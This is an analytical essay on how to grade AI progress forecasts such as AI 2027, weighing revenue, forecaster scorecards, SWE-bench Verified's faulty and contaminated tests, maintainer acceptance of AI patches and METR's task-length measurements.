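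A stronger view is that benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI even when nobody games them. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero is little use for comparing models. Both requirements favour tasks close to what models can already do. Much of a job is other work, such as finding out what a client wants or keeping a project on course for months. Anyone who holds this view should discount both *AI 2027*'s grade and the results of the forecasting survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews. About half of the survey's questions concern performance on benchmarks related to AI research.

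Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI take a more moderate position in their February 2026 report, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, which looks at benchmarks built from a wide range of digital work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with economic usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. Their view seems about right for the grade. A rising score can be decent evidence that AI is getting more useful to programmers, and still be weak evidence of when a company could do without them.

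Even an AI that fully automated coding would not fulfil the forecast, because AI research also takes other skills. Lifland wrote to Newman that everyone agrees on this. Some people nevertheless think full automation of AI research would soon follow, either because automated coders could help build AIs with the remaining skills, or because the training that makes an AI good at coding would make it nearly as good at the rest. If neither is true, even a perfect measure of coding ability would be a poor guide to the later milestones.

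Data-centre construction has a different weakness, which is that it measures an input to AI progress rather than what the AIs can do. Goodhart's law hardly applies to it, because companies spend enormous sums on data centres for their own reasons and nobody builds one to improve a scenario's grade. As Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains, computing power matters both for large training runs and for the experiments that lead to better methods, and construction gives an early, concrete sign of how fast companies' capacity is growing. But if each operation produced less capability than the scenario assumed, construction could stay on pace while the AIs fell behind.

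### Whether revenue answers the objection

Kokotajlo's main counter-evidence was revenue, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them and care little about its test scores. Newman had also described how businesses struggled to fit AI into their work. Lifland thought such anecdotes deserved little weight next to the revenue trend, which suggested that many businesses were integrating it quickly.

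Newman replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of around $60 billion was extraordinary for such a young technology, but far too low for AIs as capable as their benchmark scores implied. This suggested to him that businesses were having trouble adopting AI, that the scores didn't reflect important weaknesses, or both.

This is a good argument against taking benchmark scores at face value. It is less effective against the grade, because *AI 2027* also predicted modest revenue alongside impressive AIs. In its scenario, the leading company ends 2026 with annualized revenue of $55 billion, although by then its AIs nearly double the speed of its research on algorithms. Revenue can therefore be well below what the scores seem to imply and still be ahead of the forecast.

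Other critics doubt that revenue is good evidence about the forecast. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that revenue growth is also compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow applications that are useful but won't soon lead to human-level AI. A bubble would explain high valuations better than high revenue, though some customers are start-ups spending investors' money. The point about narrow applications is harder to dismiss, but it matters less for the first milestone, since coding is itself a narrow application. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The money that programmers' employers spend on a coding agent is fairly good evidence about coding, but much weaker evidence about the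 rest of AI research.

A reader of Newman's article suggested that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most white-collar work, even though, in the reader's view, jobs are full of tedious complications that AI shows no sign of overcoming. Predicting the first story correctly doesn't imply that the second will happen. Newman replied that his own view was similar. If this view is right, revenue has the same limitation as the benchmarks, because a company can sell a tool that helps with parts of a job even if the tool can never replace the person doing it.

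The forecasters have moved towards Newman's view of which indicator deserves the most weight. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo still called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. By August the team gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, although estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, while a METR study suggested a lower bound of about 1.04 times and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4 times. To forecast, he assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, uplift would take about two and a half years to go from the lowest figure to the highest.

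## The case that forecasters have underestimated progress

Newman complains that the 65% grade makes AI look closer to schedule than it is. Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters since early 2025 have made the opposite mistake and expected too little. Todd, who co-founded the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do) by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that he had been too cautious.

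In his account, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) made the worst forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it.

### Todd's scorecard

Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question the same people repeatedly about AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives an idea of its size: 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. Todd joined the panel that August. These are the main comparisons he makes:

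| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with checkable answers | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming problems | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
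| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Nothing large yet (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet |

Three of the seven rows are benchmarks, counting METR's time horizon. Two concern real use: revenue and the share of work tasks. The maths problem is a research achievement, and the last row is about the whole economy.

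Forecasters underestimated all three benchmarks and both measures of real use. Todd's verdict that they underestimated progress would therefore hold without the benchmarks, but the error would look smaller. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far too low, even though he was more bullish than most of the panel. AI use was about 1.4 times the forecast, and revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early. Todd's revenue forecast, $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment were right.

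*AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, since events overall have moved at 70-90% of the speed it predicted. Both complaints about forecasts can therefore be true, because a forecast can be somewhat too fast and still be more accurate than most.

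Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives nearly the same result. Under it, the gain in capability that raises a model's score from 2% to 4% would also raise a score from 10% to about 18.5%, or from 50% to 67%. Someone who extrapolates percentage-point gains from the early, flat part of this curve will underestimate gains in the middle, even if capability grows at a constant rate. Some of the benchmark misses may reflect this mistake about the curve's shape rather than an unexpected rate of progress.

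The maths forecast was the least accurate. The researchers answered in December 2024, and their example of a famous open problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Todd cautions that nobody has formally validated the result and that doing so may take years. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If either proof holds, the median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

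### Company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. He calls this only a little too optimistic, and the delay is at most a year. But it means progress ran at between 33% and 100% of the predicted pace, and most of that range is below the 70-90% for *AI 2027*.

The correction for longer forecasts depends heavily on whether the delay stays at a year or grows with the length of the forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Adding a year gives late 2027 or early 2028. Assuming progress at a third of the forecast speed gives the second half of 2030. Todd's rule comes from short forecasts, so it can't show which correction is right for longer ones.

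Even the short forecasts are hard to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not what matters. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that people often misread Amodei, who went on to say that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. A scorer has to decide whether a statement with "may" counts as a forecast, and whose code to count. Counting lines at Anthropic will make the prediction look less late than measuring useful work across the industry.

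Taylor's results look like the reverse of Todd's. She graded twelve predictions about 2025, and nine of them overestimated what would happen. The nine include Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and a forecast of 75% on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score she found was 37.2%. Taylor notes a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd's medians come from panels that included people who expected nothing remarkable and would never have posted about it.

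True-or-false grading also scores near misses the same as wild ones. One of Taylor's nine forecasts gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but if the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the forecast was only about nine months early.

### The AI 2025 survey

Todd chose his comparisons afterwards. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had people commit to answers on a fixed list of questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 people who took part, and the main results were these:

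| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

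The respondents' benchmark forecasts were too high once, on SWE-bench Verified, close twice and too low twice. The good result on FrontierMath was partly lucky, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a much higher score, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. On Cybench, some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

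Revenue reached $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast of $16 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the gap, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew about 4.8-fold. At the steady growth rate needed to get from $6.4 billion to $16 billion in a year, revenue would have taken about 20 months to reach $30.4 billion. It took 12 months, which gives a pace multiplier of about 1.7.

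Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Those who gave a range were supposed to be 80% confident that it contained the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified.

Half of the forecasters recruited by the AI Digest expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Most were recruited through X and the AI Digest's newsletter, so they don't represent forecasters in general, but a group this bullish should have been among the least likely to underestimate revenue. They did overestimate public concern, as AI Futures Project did in its scenario.

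### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that several groups underestimated AI progress over several years. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risk. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had since resolved. Participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than they expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

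In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about LEAP. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* states that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, both groups expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. Even so, their median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. Todd says a model had already reached three hours in April, which would mean the low end of that range was out of date by the time the survey closed.

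Superforecasters may underestimate AI progress because they habitually assume that an unusual trend will return to its long-run average, which is usually sensible in geopolitics. Todd half-assumed this about AI in early 2025, and it led him to forecast slower progress than actually occurred.

Some claims of underestimation are weaker because they compare an old forecast with newer ones. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when companies would have it, which led her to a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that she got most of her premises right but put AGI about twenty years too late. Nobody has built AGI, however, so the twenty years is the gap between her date and the dates people now favour.

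*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that Todd was the only forecaster in its collection to move his AGI date earlier during 2025, but that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Old forecasts would therefore have looked less mistaken when judged against current opinion at the end of 2025 than four months later.

### Models the public cannot use

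Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Zvi quotes, argues that outsiders underestimate progress because AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones. He adds that the companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power that ordinary users have, so they get better results even from the same model.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* made an earlier version of this argument, disputing the view that METR's time horizons double only every seven months. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This surprised many people, but by the commenter's calculation it was on trend if horizons doubled about every three and a half months. Google's AI also won gold, which made luck a less likely explanation. The calculation assumes that olympiad problems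 belong on the same trend as METR's software tasks.

A delay before release makes progress look slower only if the delay grows. If public models were always four months behind internal ones, outsiders would see a lower level of ability but the same speed. If the gap instead grew from one month to five over a year, public models would gain only eight months' worth of progress in twelve months. That would look like a pace of 0.67, even though progress inside the companies had not slowed.

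Zvi thinks Anthropic's models show such an effect. Adding the scores of its most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The internal models' scores don't fit the explanation that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, although the public models alone could support it.

The gap between internal and released models matters for *AI 2027* because its milestones concern what the leading company has internally. The gap probably made little difference to the February grade, because the delay before release was short in 2025. A grader who wants to allow for a wider gap today has to rely on information controlled by the companies, which can benefit from appearing to be ahead.

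### A fault that affects both complaints

Anyone who accepts Newman's objection to the 65% grade has to apply it to Todd's scorecard too. If benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI is nearly on *AI 2027*'s schedule, they are also weak evidence that superforecasters generally underestimate the speed of AI progress. The objection also applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's verdict on its median expert, which rests on benchmark performance, and to the scores of Anthropic's internal models.

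The measures on which Todd found the largest errors are also very similar to each other. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and open maths problems all have checkable answers, and companies can train models intensively on such tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people in the industry had hoped that this training would carry over to messier work. But during 2025 it became apparent that models had become much better at maths, logic and coding without a similar improvement elsewhere. The three large errors may therefore reflect a single surprise about progress on checkable tasks.

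The maths results answer part of the objection. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. If the proofs hold, FrontierMath scores were a good proxy for research ability in mathematics. That is still a long way from managing an AI research project, where it can take weeks to find out whether an idea was any good.

Better benchmark forecasts wouldn't necessarily settle when AGI will arrive. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later scored about equally well on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI points out that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about the date, because some trust benchmarks less.

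Forecasts of AI research uplift would be a better test, but there are few to score. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate in several hypothetical situations. Nobody can score those answers unless the situations arise. Zvi mentions one forecast for 2026, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's later estimate for Anthropic makes that look too low, although the bottom of METR's range was 1.3, the same as the top of Greenblatt's.

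## Benchmark scores and useful software work

SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest indicators in AI Futures Project's February grade. It is also one of the easiest to examine, because its tasks, tests and solutions are public. Several groups have checked what its scores measure, and their results help show how much of the shortfall against *AI 2027* came from slow progress and how much from the test itself.

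### How the benchmark works

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. When someone finds a fault in an open-source program, they describe it in a post called an *issue*. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a *pull request*, and the program's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it. The original SWE-bench was built from issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 projects written in the programming language Python, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The AI gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write its own repair, or *patch*.

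Two sets of automatic tests decide whether the patch passes. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other set passed before and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The AI can't see the tests and gets credit only if its patch passes all of them. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, searched its database for a user even when nobody had supplied a username. The human repair made the function stop early in that case.

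Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of how well AI solves real software issues.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are real, but they cover a small part of a programmer's job. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that reviewers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three tasks seemed likely to take more than four hours. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. Brand and Denain still thought the benchmark much more realistic than earlier ones that ask for short programs written from scratch, because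 the AI has to navigate a large existing codebase.

### Two scores for one model

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project graded this prediction against Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. But *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, gave the same model's score as 80% and concluded that reality was only about a month behind the scenario.

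The extra points almost certainly come from extra attempts. R&D World lists Opus 4.1 at 74.5% in standard runs and 79.4% with *parallel test-time compute*, in which the model attempts each task several times and a scoring system picks one attempt to submit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* also gives both kinds of score for the company's next model, 77.2% in standard runs and 82.0% with the extra computing power.

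The table below shows how much this matters. It uses the same deadline as the LessWrong post, the end of August 2025, and an assumed rise in the scenario's score of the same number of points every day.

| Model | Set-up | Score | Share of forecast gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Standard | 74.5% | 19% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Extra attempts | 79.4% | 57% | 0.69 |
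| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Standard | 77.2% | 40% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Extra attempts | 82.0% | 77% | 0.64 |

Reading "mid-2025" as the end of June lowers the paces by about two-fifths. Replacing 0.23 with 0.69 raises the overall grade by only about six percentage points if SWE-bench supplies half of the benchmark category and that category is a quarter of the grade. If the grade is instead an average of all fifteen predictions, it rises by about three points.

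A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* objected to counting the higher scores because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts they took, and enough attempts could cost more than paying a person to do the work. The author replied that benchmarks measure capability rather than cost, and that no earlier model could have reached these scores at any price.

When measuring pace, it is especially important that the starting and final scores come from the same kind of set-up. The scenario's starting figure of 72% looks too high for a standard run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best coding models when *AI 2027* came out, scored 62.3% in its standard set-up and 70.2% when assisted by extra machinery, according to Brand and Denain. Comparing 72% with the standard score of Opus 4.1 therefore probably understates progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.1, standard scores rose by 12.2 points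 and assisted scores by 9.2, so the forecast gain of 13 points was much closer to what happened than the official grade suggests. The forecast level of 85% was still clearly too high for either set-up.

### What was wrong with the tests

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

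The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the code-checking program Pylint, for example, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair fails if it uses another name, even though the task description never mentions that one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a single pull request, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

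Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If an AI can't pass any of them through coding skill, that skill alone can earn at most about 83.6%, below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted. The limit is approximate because an AI might guess the expected name, and because the engineers didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved. Brand and Denain had closely examined 40 of the hardest tasks and estimated in 2025 that only 5-10% of the benchmark was faulty.

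The faulty tests don't explain most of the mid-2025 miss. A model at 72% could still gain 11.6 points before reaching the ceiling, and Opus 4.1's standard score gained 2.5 of them, or 22% instead of 19%. The faults matter more for judging the trend since then. OpenAI notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. A model at 80.9% was less than three points below the ceiling, so progress on the benchmark would have slowed even if models were improving as fast as ever.

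The audit also found a problem that raises scores. The benchmark's issues and solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 rounds. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included details of the later Django release that introduced the setting.

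OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and stopped reporting scores. It had some commercial interest in doing so, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI had helped to make the test, and it published examples from its own model as well as its rivals'.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, in a comment below *Checking in on AI-2027*, estimated that models reached 85% about 10 to 12 months late. Taken at face value, with a deadline at the end of August, this is a pace of about 0.3. But if models can't score 85% through skill alone, when they reached it depends partly on when companies trained them on the answers.

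### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

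If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass, which the engineers thought was the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks. The score therefore includes both wrong failures and wrong passes, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

Someone who forecasts a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified is predicting how good AI will be at fixing bugs, but also how many tests are faulty, how much AI companies will train on the benchmark, and how many attempts a model will get. A grader can mark the forecast wrong, but can't tell from the miss which of these the forecaster misjudged.

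The test can change too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models scored significantly higher after a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools and limits Epoch uses to run the benchmark. *AI 2027* also predicted 65% on OSWorld, whose developers later replaced it with a corrected version. Between versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% and the score of OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by naming the version and set-up, or by predicting something closer to the work, such as the share of AI patches that maintainers accept without changes.

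### Whether maintainers would use the code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often software maintainers would accept AI-written patches. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They judged each patch as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AIs' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

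The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some of these for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, problems an engineer could often fix quickly. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR's earlier *Research update* (2025) found much the same with 18 tasks from two large projects. AI agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it was, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor quality. Those tasks were far bigger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of changed code, compared with about 17 in the later study.

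METR notes that the AIs had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after comments, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be quite different in size for the models of late 2026.

For a pace multiplier, the size of the gap between test scores and acceptance matters less than whether it is growing. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. Including only models that were the best at release shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

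Adjusted acceptance would also rise more slowly in points than test scores if it stayed a constant proportion of them. Judging by the number of patches from each model that passed the tests, test scores rose by roughly 28 points a year, and adjusted acceptance averaged about 57% of the test score. If it had been exactly 57% for every model, acceptance would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than test scores, and the actual difference was no bigger. METR's study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstate how much usable work an AI produces, but it gives little reason to think they overstate how fast that amount is growing in percentage terms.

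Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that benchmarks in general may show the right rate of progress while overstating how much real work AIs can do. It treats as certain that there is a "messiness tax" when AIs move from tests to real work, but only suspects that this tax is a fixed multiplier on the length of task they can handle. Suppose AIs can do real tasks only a quarter as long as those they can do in tests, and both lengths double every six months. Real ability then stays a year behind the test results but improves just as fast. A forecaster who accepts this can use a benchmark's rate of progress but should add a delay to the predicted date.

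### Tests of whole jobs

Other researchers have tried to build benchmarks that look more like paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers about 44 occupations, professionals write tasks from their own jobs, and trained reviewers compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported on the first results in his newsletter in September 2025 and thought the models were already extremely close to matching people (Import AI, 2025).

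A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents whole freelance projects and measures how often a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Both results are a year old and models have improved enormously since, so neither shows what AI can do now. But models of the same generation appeared nearly as good as professionals on the earlier test while failing almost every project in this one.

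Much of the difference comes from what counts as a task. A GDPval task is a self-contained piece of work with a clear product. A freelance project can involve many such pieces that have to fit together, and one serious mistake can make the client reject the whole project. If a project has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes about 12% of projects without a mistake. Performance on whole projects therefore matters more for forecasting when AI can replace a programmer, and not just help one.

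### Why scores and usefulness come apart

Part of the explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark. SWE-bench kept only pull requests that came with tests, and Brand and Denain point out that this favours small, isolated bugs. SWE-bench Verified then dropped more than two-thirds of the tasks its engineers reviewed. Many of those were unfair, but some were only unclear, and a programmer at work would have asked a colleague what the issue meant. Another reason is that most researchers ten years ago did not expect language models to do economically useful work soon, so they built cheap, simple tests that could show progress from one weak system to the next.

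Developers also optimise for the test, often by legitimate means. Anthropic reports that it got Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with an added instruction to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write its own tests before starting. This suits a difficult bug, but a customer who needs a one-line repair may not want to pay for the extra work. The software that surrounds a model, called a *scaffold*, can affect the score even more. One version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% with a scaffold DeepSeek chose. Brand and Denain warn that a scaffold designed for SWE-bench may not help with other code.

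SWE-bench also has a problem that caused some of Todd's errors: equal steps in score aren't equal steps in ability. Based on the time estimates for its tasks, a model that could do every task up to 15 minutes long and nothing longer would score 39%. With a limit of an hour it would score 91%, and with a limit of four hours about 99%. The first fourfold increase adds 52 points, and the second adds only 8. Real models don't have such a sharp limit, but their scores still depend heavily on how many tasks the designers happened to include at each level of difficulty.

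Inferring a slowdown or an acceleration from a chart of scores is therefore risky. A ten-point jump might mean that models have become much better at programming, or that they have learned one trick that solves fifty similar tasks. The paces in the table above have the same weakness, because they are calculated as if each point between 72% and 85% took equally long to gain. A grader can avoid this assumption by grading forecasts only on the date when a model crosses a stated threshold, but must then wait for the crossing and has much less data in the meantime.

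### Combining many benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that nobody has to rely on SWE-bench alone. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a combined score should be less sensitive to the faults of any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine scores without assuming that ability grows at any particular rate, so researchers can use it to look for an acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the same approach, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 tests and 264 models. SWE-bench Verified is still one of the tests, but one faulty test among so many has only a limited effect.

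Combining benchmarks into one score works well against faults that differ between benchmarks. It also helps with unequal steps, since the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty instead of treating every point alike. It does much less about faults that benchmarks share. If designers everywhere prefer short tasks with clear answers, the combined score mostly measures ability at such tasks. Twenty benchmarks that rise together may then amount to only three or four independent pieces of evidence. The steps on the combined scale also depend on the statistical model, so a gain of ten points doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in useful work.

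Benchmarks are more reliable when people use them to rank models, and METR says its results are no reason to stop doing so. Even then, close scores can mislead. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

### When a benchmark understates progress

Most of these faults make AI look more useful than it is, and in objecting to the 65% grade, Newman assumes that benchmarks err in this direction. But SWE-bench Verified may have understated AI's usefulness in 2025. Between May and August, the best standard score from Anthropic's models rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. By the beginning of September, Anthropic reported that use of Claude Code had grown more than tenfold in three months, a figure that AI Futures Project cites in its grading. A grader who looked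 only at the benchmark would have seen almost no progress while many programmers were taking up coding agents.

A small rise in ability can cause a large rise in use if it makes checking an agent's work quicker than doing the work oneself. SWE-bench gives no credit for a patch that is nearly right, but a programmer can tell the agent what is wrong and ask it to try again, so a failed task may delay her by only a few minutes. People also use agents for work that the benchmark leaves out, such as explaining unfamiliar code or building a quick prototype that no maintainer will review.

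Rapid adoption of the agents suggests that AI's usefulness to programmers had not fallen as far behind the scenario as the SWE-bench score had. It doesn't prove that the agents made programmers much faster. Claude Code was a new product, so its early growth started from a low base, and people may try a tool because it is new or because their employer pays for it.

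## Task-length measurements and records of real work

METR's time horizon did far better than SWE-bench Verified in the AI Futures Project's February grade. Unlike SWE-bench scores, it has no ceiling, because METR expresses its results in hours of human work. But a horizon only describes the tasks METR chose. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their agents did in ordinary research work, which look far less impressive.

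### How METR arrives at a number of hours

The people METR pays to attempt its tasks are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

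$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

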